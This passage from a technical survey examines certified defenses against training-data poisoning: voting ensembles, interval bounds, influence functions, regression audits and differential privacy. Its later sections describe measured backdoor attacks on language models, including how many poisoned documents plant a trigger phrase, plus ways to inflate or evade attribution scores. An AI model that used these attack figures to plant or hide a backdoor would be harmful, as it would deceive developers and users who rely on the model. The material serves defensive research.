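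Unlike a classifier, which returns one label, a language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A voting certificate for the tenth token holds only if the first nine stay the same, so it fails if the attacker can change the third. Voting on whole replies would avoid this problem, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and replies of 100 tokens, the models would seldom write exactly the same reply, so no reply would lead by much.

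In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on every token. Each model receives the prompt and the tokens chosen so far, and all of them continue from the winning token. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate among its tokens. If the attacker changes no more examples than that, the first token cannot change. Every model then receives the same input for the second token as it would without the attack, so that token cannot change either, and so on to the end of the passage.

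Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish two properties that a developer might want to certify. A reply is stable against k changes if no k changes to the training data can alter any of its tokens. It is valid if no k changes can make the ensemble produce an output from a predefined list of harmful ones. Suppose a user asks how to clean a kitchen counter. If changes to the training data can make the reply begin with "To sanitize" instead of "You should", the reply is not stable, even though the change is harmless. Validity only rules out the listed harmful outputs, which could include a recommendation to mix bleach with ammonia.

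Their algorithm for validity, Targeted Partition Aggregation, works out the attacker's cheapest way to make a chosen token win. The attacker always takes a vote from whichever token is leading and gives it to the target. Here is an invented case with 20 models, in which the harmful target is "Mix":

| Changed examples | "Apply" | "Rinse" | "Use" | "Mix" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
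| 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The first three changes leave "Apply" tied with "Rinse", and after that the attacker has to take votes from both. "Mix" cannot catch up with five changes, but it could tie with six and would win with seven. The token is therefore valid against five changes. It is stable against only one, because two changed votes would put "Rinse" ahead of "Apply" by nine to eight.

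The formula printed in the paper gives the target's final number of votes, but it should give the number of votes the attacker has to add. These are equal when the target starts with no votes, as "Mix" does here. If the target started with two votes, the printed formula's result would be too high by two.

#### Tool calls

The largest experiment concerned an AI agent that chooses which software tool to call. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100. On each shard, they fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open language model with a billion parameters. They counted every valid tool call other than the ensemble's choice as harmful. The median certified radius was 249, against a ceiling of 250, so for a typical request nearly all 500 models chose the same tool.

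Changing 249 examples changes 0.5% of the dataset. That number is close to the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in published pretraining experiments, although those experiments attacked a different stage. By the paper's count, 249 additions or removals correspond to 124 edited examples.

The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Its wrong choices can also have large certificates. When the researchers trained only the last three layers of each copy, which makes the ensemble faster to run, accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius fell to 163.

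#### Preference training

In preference training, a developer trains a model on pairs of replies to favor the better one in each pair. Ghitu and Wicker split Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless replies into 20 shards and used three open models of one to four billion parameters. The validity tests used the helpful but potentially unsafe reply in each pair as the harmful target. The ranges below cover all three models.

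| What the certificate excludes | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the first token, simple vote | 86–95% of prompts | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| Any change to the first token, vote with run-off | 100% | 91–96% | 42–62% |
| A harmful first token | 100% | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| Any change to the opening of the reply, vote with run-off | first 8 tokens on average | 3–5 tokens | about 1 token |
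| Continuing a harmful reply | 20–25 tokens on average | 18–22 tokens | 8–9 tokens |

In a run-off, all the models choose between the two leading tokens, so models that first voted for other tokens still affect the result. Twenty models can withstand at most about nine changes, since withstanding nine already requires a simple vote to be almost unanimous. In the last row, the researchers gave the ensemble the start of the harmful reply and tested whether an attacker could make it produce the next token. This test is stricter than normal use, where the model would first have to begin the harmful reply by itself.

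A certificate for a group of prompts can be stronger than the separate certificates combined, because the changed examples that would corrupt one reply may not affect another. Ghitu and Wicker certified that, over batches of 100 prompts with nine changed examples in total, at least 92% of first tokens could not become the harmful one. This guarantee is useful when an attacker must succeed across many prompts or several turns of a conversation, but less so when one bad reply is enough.

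Voting on every token is slow, so the researchers also had each model write five tokens before the ensemble voted on the phrase. The guarantees were similar for the start of the reply and became stronger further on. Ghitu and Wicker found that this happened because the models often fell back on a standard refusal, and an ensemble is easy to certify when it refuses most requests in the same words. Small shards made these refusals more common.

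They also attacked the ensembles by poisoning about 10% of the preference data so that the phrase "What do you think?" would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. This is far more than nine changes, so no certificate applied. The attack still succeeded less often against the ensemble than against a single model in all 24 comparisons. In the most vulnerable case, using an ensemble reduced the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. Certificates are worst-case figures, so a real attacker may need to change many more examples than a certificate covers.

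### Bounding every model that training could have produced

For developers who cannot replace their model with an ensemble, Abstract Gradient Training, from Sosnin and colleagues, analyzes one training run without changing the model. It fixes the starting weights, the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate. For each parameter, it keeps an interval guaranteed to contain every value the parameter could have reached if someone had changed up to n examples.

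All the parameter intervals start with zero width. At each training step, the program finds the largest and smallest gradient that each example could give for any parameters inside the current intervals. It then widens the intervals to cover the worst case in which up to n examples in the batch were changed. After the last step, it runs the test input through all parameters in the final intervals at once. If the lowest possible score of the chosen answer is above the highest possible score of every other answer, no allowed change could have altered the output.

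With a batch of 10,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.02 and gradients whose entries lie between −1 and 1, replacing one example can directly move a parameter by at most 0.02 × 2 ÷ 10,000, or four millionths, in one step. But the parameters are then uncertain, which makes the gradients of all the unchanged examples uncertain too, so the intervals widen at every later step. The program also treats each parameter as if it could take its worst value independently of the others, a combination that real training would never produce.

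Sosnin and colleagues measured the resulting slack on a model with ten parameters and 128 training points, where the attacker could relabel one point. The simple intervals had a total width of 339.7. Solving the problem exactly reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes instead of about two seconds.

The larger experiments used small networks and often trained only their last layers. In one, a network with two convolutional layers and a 100-unit layer learned to recognize abnormal retinal scans. The researchers fine-tuned its final layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from a class that an attacker might have mislabeled. The guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the model before fine-tuning only when at least 600 labels per batch were wrong. On MNIST, with each image reduced to 32 numbers, the method was faster than Deep Partition Aggregation but gave weaker guarantees at every number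 of changed labels tested.

A system that answers queries with differential privacy can also use these certificates to add less noise when an answer would stay the same after many changes. Sosnin and colleagues show that if a yes-or-no answer is stable against n replaced examples, its smooth sensitivity is at most e^(−βn), where β can be as large as ε/6. With ε = 2 and n = 15, this limit is 0.0067. The noise then has a scale of about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for the usual method, which assumes that any answer might change. The privacy guarantee covers only that one answer, and each further answer uses more of the privacy budget.

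#### Exact answers for very small models

An interval method can fail to certify a stable output. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) removed this limitation for very small models in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. They wrote the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem, with yes-or-no variables for which examples the attacker changes. Solving the problem completely finds the most damaging attack and proves that no worse one exists.

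The experiments used models with a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training points. On a set of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only if the attacker changed fewer than six labels. For larger attacks, it still gave a valid limit, but not necessarily an exact one. On the same problems, older interval methods guaranteed only 0% accuracy. Exact answers at this scale are mainly useful for showing how loose the faster methods are and what the worst attacks look like.

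Faster computers alone are unlikely to make exact certification practical for large models. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that exact certification is NP-complete even for the linear classifiers it studies, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Lower limits are easier to compute and can still be informative for individual inputs. On a census income dataset, the paper's tool certified 5% of test points against more than 500 changes but could certify nothing for 85%.

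#### Combining the two methods

Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that one changed example can flip any model's vote, which is often far too pessimistic. Suppose ten models vote eight to two. An attacker must flip three votes to force a tie, so the standard certificate covers two changed examples. If an analysis of each model shows that flipping its vote takes at least 30 changed labels, the attacker needs at least 90 to force a tie, so the certificate covers 89.

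Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, do this calculation efficiently by finding the set of votes an attacker could turn with the fewest label changes. On CIFAR-10, ten shards with this extra information withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels at the median than 1,000 shards without it. The result applies only to label changes, and the exact analysis of each model relies on a mathematical description of infinitely wide networks. The interval method could be used for ordinary networks, but they report that its bounds become meaningless within a few training steps, especially with many classes. A language model's next token is one of tens of thousands of classes, so this approach is still far from certifying a language model.

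### What a certificate leaves out

Certificates for a fixed set of test questions help little against a backdoor, because its trigger is unlikely to be among them. With a voting ensemble, a certificate can be computed from the vote counts for each question as it arrives. If an input contains a trigger and the vote is decisive enough, the answer is the one that clean training data would have given for the same input. This protects against the backdoor only if the trigger does not also fool a model trained without poisoned data, as Wang and Feizi (2023) state in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*.

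The guarantee also covers only the data that the developer split or tracked. All 500 tool-calling models started from the same pretrained model, so a poisoned document in its pretraining data could affect all 500 votes, and the certified radius of 249 would offer no protection. The preference-training results have the same limitation, as does the retinal network, whose earlier layers the analysis treats as given. To extend a voting certificate to pretraining, a developer would have to pretrain a separate language model on each shard, which would contain only a small fraction of the text.

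A certificate also cannot correct errors that are common throughout the training data. If thousands of web pages recommend the same useless remedy, nearly every shard will contain some of them, and nearly every model will recommend it. The vote will be close to unanimous, so the wrong answer will have one of the largest certified radii in the test.

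## Estimating each example's influence with data attribution

A developer who cannot retrain a model with noise or replace it with an ensemble can still estimate how each training example affected it. Most data attribution methods start from the influence function.

### The formula

We can give each training example a weight, where 1 means it counts normally and 0 means it is absent. The model's behavior is then a function f(w) of the list of weights w. Removing example i lowers its weight from 1 to 0, and finding the new value of f would require retraining. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes the usual shortcut, which is to take the slope of f at the original weights and extend it as a straight line. This predicts that removing example i changes f by −∂f/∂wᵢ.

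For a model at the exact minimum of its training loss, this slope follows from two steps.

1. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Without example z they no longer do, so the parameters shift until the remaining gradients cancel again. The size of the shift depends on the curvature of the total training loss, which the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives, describes. The shift is approximately H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z.
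2. The shift changes the behavior φ according to its own gradient, ∇φ.

Together they give

effect of removing z ≈ ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

If φ is the loss on a test text, a positive score means that removing z would make the model worse at predicting that text. Some papers use the opposite sign.

A simple test of the formula is to estimate how the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 changes when 10 is removed. The mean, 4, minimizes the sum of ½(θ − x)², so the gradient for 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. Each number adds 1 to the curvature, so H = 5. The behavior is the mean itself, with gradient 1, so the formula predicts a change of −6/5 = −1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5.

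The estimate is too small because the formula still uses the curvature of all five numbers after one is removed. With n numbers, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true effect, so the error is negligible for a million numbers. But a large dataset does not always make the error small. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) report in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more, influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples, even in logistic regression, a simple classification method. Their rescaled version is more accurate and needs little extra computation.

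### Why it fails for deep networks

The derivation assumes that the model is at a minimum of the training loss and that the Hessian, H, is invertible. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually meet neither condition. Developers rarely train until the loss stops falling, so the gradients do not cancel. Many changes to the parameters also leave the predictions unchanged, so the loss has zero curvature in those directions, and inverting H would mean dividing by zero. In other directions the curvature is negative, so the model is not at a minimum.

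The standard remedy is damping, which adds a positive number to the curvature in every direction. This makes the inverse exist, but the formula then estimates something slightly different from the leave-one-out effect.

### Repairs

The Hessian's size is another obstacle, since it has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Methods for language models therefore approximate the curvature from the training gradients, treat each layer separately, and often compress every gradient by random projection. K-FAC, a widely used approximation, represents each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices, and EK-FAC refines this approximation.

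Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compress the stored gradients further in *LoRIF* by writing each one as a product of two thin matrices. They built an index of 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The index took up 1,335 GiB, and scoring the examples against 1,000 queries then took 14 minutes. They have not yet tested the method on a full pretraining corpus.

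A different repair drops the assumption of a minimum and follows the steps that training actually took. Suppose z was in the batch at step s. Leaving it out of that update would have displaced the parameters slightly, and each later step would have altered the displacement. For plain SGD, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the effect on a test loss after step T as

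η_s ∇ℓ(test)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇ℓ(z).

Here η_t is the learning rate at step t, H_t is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch, and I is the identity matrix. Each factor in brackets usually shrinks the displacement in directions where the loss curves upward and enlarges it where the loss curves downward. Researchers call this calculation unrolling.

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, computes the slope ∂f/∂wᵢ exactly by differentiating backward through the whole training run. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), this takes about as much compute as training the model and must be repeated for each behavior. But one calculation gives a prediction for every set of removed examples. MAGIC holds the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, so its scores apply to one particular model rather than to the average over many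 training runs.

The method works only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so a developer would have to modify them first. The method gives the exact slope for small changes in weight, but extrapolating from that slope may not accurately predict the effect of removing an example completely.

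Datamodels estimate influence without derivatives. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record how each one behaves. They then fit a linear rule that predicts the behavior from the list of included examples, and each example's coefficient is its estimated effect. The score for counterfactual memorization uses a similar comparison and took 400 models per dataset, but training hundreds of copies of a frontier language model for this purpose is infeasible.

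### Checking scores by retraining

The direct test of an influence score is to remove the example, retrain the model and measure what changes. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small for 50 sequences chosen at random from a training set of 1,024. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out one of the chosen sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs. They needed that many seeds because the effect of one sequence is small compared with the random variation between runs. The rank correlation between scores and measured effects, averaged over 487 test texts, was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method. Testing all 1,024 sequences this way would have taken 51,250 runs.

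Most researchers use a test that needs less compute, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They retrain on random subsets of the data and predict each new model's behavior by adding up the attribution scores of the examples it was trained on. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, so 1 means the predicted order was exactly right and 0 means it was no better than chance. On 232,585 training sequences, LoRIF reached 0.34 and EK-FAC reached 0.39, but EK-FAC took 20 hours to score the 487 test texts, while LoRIF took less than five minutes.

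In the first tests of MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data. MAGIC's correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions. Earlier methods reached 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than chance on the language model.

Training a language model from scratch was much harder to analyze. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models of 86 and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and artificial arithmetic problems. In a full run of the smaller model, the quantity that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, this compounded to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth gave finite scores, but their LDS was only 0.17–0.22, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

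MAGIC did work over short stretches, with a median LDS between 0.86 and 0.99 across four windows of 100 steps in the larger model. Even there, the ranking of individual blocks of text was valid only for that run. With a different seed, batch size or optimizer, the correlation between rankings of the same blocks was between −0.01 and 0.09. Such scores can help explain how one existing model came about, but a low score is poor evidence that a document would matter as little the next time the developer trains on the same data.

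Deng and colleagues identified the sources of unrolling's errors. Many methods use the formula for SGD, although developers train most language models with AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts each parameter's step size using past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared both formulas' estimates with the actual effect of leaving an example out of a single update, which they measured by rerunning the rest of training. The table gives rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

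| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With the right optimizer, most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training, which fits what Lee and colleagues found. The approximation is therefore likely to be less accurate for pretraining, which combines high learning rates with very long runs.

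### Checking whether the top-ranked examples are relevant

Another way to test attribution is to plant or isolate the evidence for a behavior and check whether the scores identify it. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained each model twice, once on all the text and once without the sentences that showed a chosen property, such as a grammatical pattern or a link between two names in a fact. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so the removed sentences must have caused the difference.

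In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property when it was a pattern like "There are few cars", but at most 30% did when it was a reflexive pronoun such as "himself". The figure for these pronouns was considerably higher in models trained on less text, and an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the sentences that lacked the property were indirectly relevant, so not all of them were errors. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

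In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on 50 invented facts, each about a made-up function that always returns a certain value. They varied the number of documents about each fact from one to 50, and worded every document differently. For a fact with N documents, they measured how many of those documents were among the N highest-scoring ones.

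An influence method called TRAK found about 90% of the relevant documents when each fact had one, but less than 10% when each fact had 50. EK-FAC, another influence method, fell from 70% to 45% over the same change. When the researchers added irrelevant documents worded like the test question, TRAK found almost none of the relevant ones.

Part of the cause is the usual training loss. If a model gives a token probability p, the gradient for that token contains a factor of 1 − p, so a token predicted with 99% confidence contributes almost nothing. As a result, the better a model has learned a fact, the weaker the signal from the documents it was learned from. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

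That is an improvement for finding sources, but "influence" has two meanings here. If a model learns the same fact from 50 documents, an accurate leave-one-out score for each would be close to zero. The benchmark counts that as a failure because it scores methods on finding every document that taught the fact.

### Why low scores do not bound influence

Even if a developer scores every document against 1,000 questions and finds only small scores, the true effects could be large, because no theorem limits how far such scores can be from the true effects in large networks. Deng and colleagues can estimate the size of the error from the original run alone. Their estimate correlates at 0.83 to 0.89 with the real error, but it doesn't guarantee that the error is small.

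Even good test results would not prove that no document shifts the loss by more than 0.01 nats. Rank correlation ignores scale, so scores that were all ten times too small could still have a perfect LDS. The tests also remove examples at random, so they could miss the most influential one. If a single sequence among 1,024 dominated the model, a random sample of 50 would include it only 5% of the time. Nor would the results cover questions outside the 1,000 or documents that nobody scored. Sindlinger and colleagues scored samples of about five million sentences instead of the full corpus to save computation.

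Copies defeat even a perfect leave-one-out score, and a regression that predicts y as a slope times x shows by how much. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, prove that deleting a set S of points lowers the slope by exactly

(sum of x·r over the points in S) ÷ (sum of x² over the points that remain),

where r is the difference between a point's y and the original prediction. Take one point at x = 1, y = 0 and two identical points at x = 10, y = 10. The slope is 200/201, or 0.995.

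| Points deleted | Change predicted by influence scores | True change |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | −0.0025 | −0.0049 |
| Both copies | −0.0050 | −0.995 |

Deleting one copy hardly changes the slope, because the other keeps it near 1, but deleting both makes it zero. Statisticians call this masking. The influence function divides by the sum of x² over all three points, which is 201, but that sum falls to 1 when both copies are deleted. It therefore underestimates the effect of deleting the pair by a factor of 201. A better approximation for single points would not have helped, because the true effect of deleting either copy alone is tiny.

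Lee and colleagues found that, in a language model, the scores of individual examples did not match the effect of removing them as a group. The worked examples in their arithmetic data had an average score near zero because many were scored as strongly helpful and many as strongly harmful. When the researchers deleted all the worked examples and continued training for eight passes over the remaining data, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size.

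### Manipulating the scores

People have a reason to tamper with attribution scores if payment or blame depends on them. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) considers contributors whose pay depends on their influence. A contributor can alter their own examples to make the gradients longer, which tends to raise the scores. The contributor plans the attack on an existing model, but it has to work on the model the developer later trains on the altered data. The paper proves that the two models are close enough for the attack to carry over, because they differ by only on the order of k/n when k of n examples change.

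*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) describes attacks that change the scores of chosen examples, and others that distort scores used to make a model fairer. Rubinstein and Hopkins construct poisoned data that would escape a detector based on ordinary influence functions, but not one based on their rescaled version. Posting the same text twice might be an easier way to avoid detection. In the regression above, a single point at x = 10 would have a leave-one-out effect of 0.99, and adding a copy cuts it to 0.005.

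### Regression audits that prove stability

In linear regression, researchers can rule out such hidden groups. The conclusion of an economic study often depends on the sign of one coefficient, such as the effect of a program on household spending. In 2020, Broderick, Giordano and Meager asked how few rows of data someone would have to delete to reverse that sign. Trying every combination is impractical. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that checking all sets of ten rows out of 100 would take about 200 days at a millionth of a second per set.

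Broderick and her co-authors instead computed an influence score for each row, deleted the k rows with the largest scores and ran the regression again. If the coefficient's sign flips, the test proves that the conclusion is fragile. By dropping less than 1% of the data, they could overturn statistically significant results from several important economic studies. If the sign does not flip, the test is inconclusive, because deleting a different set of k rows might have flipped it.

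*Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gave the first practical way to prove stability, for regressions with very few variables. Moitra and Rohatgi predicted house prices in a standard Boston dataset from every pair of features. For most pairs, they determined to within a factor of two how many deletions it would take to overturn the conclusion. Some conclusions would survive the loss of half the data, while others that had appeared stable under the earlier method were fragile. They also proved, under a standard complexity-theory assumption, that the time needed for an exact answer must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

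Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, avoid this barrier by accepting a gap between what they can prove and what is true. They split the effect of deleting a set of rows into two parts:

change in the coefficient = sum of the rows' influence scores + correction.

The equation is exact. It needs the correction because deleting rows also changes the curvature, as in the examples of the mean and the two copies. Sorting the scores gives the largest possible sum for k rows. The algorithm uses how closely each pair of rows points in the same direction to compute an upper limit on the correction that holds for every set of k rows. If the largest sum and this upper limit together are too small to reverse the sign, deleting any k rows cannot reverse it.

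They applied the method to 14 regressions from three published studies. The rows below show the only regression from a study of whether dictatorships exaggerate their economic growth, and the extremes for the other two.

| Regression | Rows of data | Variables | Deletions needed, at least | Deletions known to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth figures and night-time lights | 3,895 | 209 | 29 | 110 |
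| Cash transfers, most fragile | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, least fragile | 10,368 | 18 | 178 | 555 |
| Oregon health insurance, most fragile | 21,881 | 18 | 21 | 72 |
| Oregon health insurance, least fragile | 23,361 | 18 | 77 | 257 |

For the most fragile regression on cash transfers, the two bounds meet, so the smallest number of rows whose deletion flips the sign is exactly five out of 4,543. Elsewhere, the bounds differ by a factor of three to four. These certificates cover only deletions. They show that a conclusion does not depend on any few rows already in the data, including falsified ones, but they do not limit the effect of adding new rows.

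For a regression with a single coefficient, Konrad and Kuschnig can find exactly which k rows would change the estimate most if deleted. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the size of that change, uses it to score each row on its pull on the slope and the curvature it supplies, and selects the k highest-scoring rows. The actual change from deleting those rows becomes the next guess. The algorithm typically needs about three rounds, and it finished in about ten seconds on a billion rows with k set to one million. Deleting one observation reversed the sign of the estimated effect in two of seven microcredit trials, and deleting 15 was enough in every trial.

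Such a result does not by itself mean that a study is wrong. Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, prove that regression on independent data without extreme values is very likely to withstand the deletion of any small fraction of the rows. They trace the fragility of the cash-transfer study to extreme values, since many of the decisive rows were five or ten standard deviations above the average. Reversing the sign in that study's data took two to six times as many deletions with a regression that limits the pull of extreme values. In the study of growth figures, the decisive rows came from a few countries and years. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) adds a statistical test of whether a set's influence is larger than chance would explain.

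### What blocks the same proof for neural networks

The audits rely on an exact formula for what the regression would be without the deleted rows. No such formula exists for a neural network, whose final weights depend on the whole course of training. The limit on the correction also requires that enough curvature remains in every direction after any k deletions. Rubinstein and Hopkins needed a second algorithm for regressions that sort rows into categories, because deleting a whole category leaves one direction with no curvature. In a large network, many directions have no curvature even before any deletions.

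Scale adds to the difficulty. Rubinstein and Hopkins's program handles about 30,000 rows and 1,000 variables on one processor core. Its main limit is memory, since it stores three tables with an entry for every pair of rows. For VaultGemma's roughly 12.7 billion training sequences, each table would have about 1.6 × 10²⁰ entries. They name logistic regression as an important next step, but it is still far simpler than a neural network.

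For a linear model on top of a finished network, it is feasible to calculate at least how many training examples would have to be deleted to change a prediction by a given amount. Konrad and Kuschnig used a fixed language model to compute similarity values for 5,749 pairs of sentences, then fitted a one-variable regression from those values to human ratings of the pairs' similarity. For one pair with a predicted rating of 0.81, they calculated that at least 2,545 other pairs would have to be deleted to push the prediction above 1, the top of the scale. The calculation is exact for the regression data but does not cover the text that trained the language model.

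## When many examples carry the same content

A phone number may appear on a dozen pages, and an attacker who can post one web page can usually post hundreds. Researchers can calculate exactly how a group of examples affects a regression. For a neural network, they can limit the group's effect through differential privacy or voting, but both limits weaken as the group grows.

### From one change to many

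Group privacy is the guarantee for k changed units that follows from a guarantee for one. If two training sets D and D′ differ in k units, we can turn one into the other a unit at a time. Each step multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε and adds at most δ, and later steps also multiply the δ that earlier ones added. After k steps,

Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

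The table applies this formula at ε = 2. The middle column covers a backdoor that clean training would produce by accident once in a million runs. The last column covers behavior that clean training would never produce, and uses VaultGemma's δ.

| Changed units | Limit if the chance was one in a million, δ = 0 | Limit if the chance was zero, δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 in a million | 1.1 in ten billion |
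| 3 | 0.04% | 7 in a billion |
| 5 | 2.2% | 4 in ten million |
| 6 | 16% | 3 in a million |
| 7 | none | 2 in 100,000 |
| 10 | none | 0.8% |
| 12 | none | 46% |
| 13 | none | none |

Once the formula gives 100% or more, the bound is empty, meaning it rules nothing out. For the one-in-a-million backdoor, this happens at seven changes. For the bound to rule anything out at 250 changes, ε would have to be below ln(1,000,000)/250, or about 0.055. With VaultGemma's δ, the bound is empty for any behavior at 13 or more sequences. An attacker who rewrites existing sequences needs about half as many, since each rewrite counts as two changes.

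Ma and colleagues prove that their limit on poisoning weakens in the same way. If δ = 0, changing k training examples can cut the attacker's expected cost, the score that an attack tries to lower, by at most a factor of e^(kε). To divide it by 1,000, an attacker has to change at least 70 examples at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 2 the minimum is only four. The expected cost can never reach zero when δ = 0, but if δ is positive and the cost has a maximum, the theorem no longer rules this out once k is large enough.

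### Attacks that fall short of the bound

An attack can still fail when the bound is empty, because an empty bound means only that this particular proof cannot rule the attack out. To test how closely the bound matches what attacks achieve, Ma and colleagues attacked private versions of logistic and ridge regression, which add random noise either to the training objective or to the finished model. Their attacker knew all the training data and everything about the training method except the random noise.

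Changing ten of 317 artificial data points at ε = 0.1 made little progress toward any of three attack goals, but changing more points had a larger effect. In a dataset of 310 orthopedic patients, also at ε = 0.1, attacks on up to 100 records pushed the model toward classifying ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. At ε = 1, changing 100 of 1,598 wine records substantially raised the predicted quality of a poor wine.

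In the wine experiment, the theorem would have allowed the cost to fall by a factor of e^100, a number with 44 digits. None of the attacks reached its theoretical limit. Ma and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The theorem relies only on training being differentially private, not on how the particular model learns, so the true limit may be tighter. Their attacks may also not be the strongest possible, in which case the gap would not protect against a better attacker.

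### How many documents a backdoor takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, directly measured how many poisoned documents an attack needs. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random and repeated every setting with three random seeds.

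The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by the rise in perplexity, or how unpredictable the generated text is. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably broken text. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and had raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. So a developer cannot assume that a tiny share of the data is harmless. A growing dataset does not make an attack harder either, because the attacker needs about as many documents as before and has more places to put them.

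Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to answer in German after a trigger. At each dataset size, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time. The number needed does depend on how the developer trains the model. On the smallest dataset, reducing the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised it from 20 to 90. In a similar experiment with a Llama model, a backdoor learned at the start of fine-tuning almost disappeared after the model trained on enough clean examples.

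VaultGemma's guarantee is far from covering such an attack. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them would fill about 410 of VaultGemma's sequences. The group privacy formula is loose, but even better accounting could not give a useful limit for that many sequences. The accounting must cover the worst case, in which all 410 sequences push the model in the same direction with gradients of the maximum length C. Each sequence takes part in about four steps, so their combined push over training is about 1,670C. The noise in that direction adds up to a standard deviation of σC√T, or about 194C. The push is therefore 8.6 standard deviations, enough to make a one-in-a-million outcome nearly certain.

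For 13 sequences, the same calculation gives a push of 53C, only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a tighter calculation could probably give a useful limit where the standard formula gives none. Real poisoned documents are unlikely to push in the same direction at every step, so the true effect of 410 sequences could be much smaller than the worst case.
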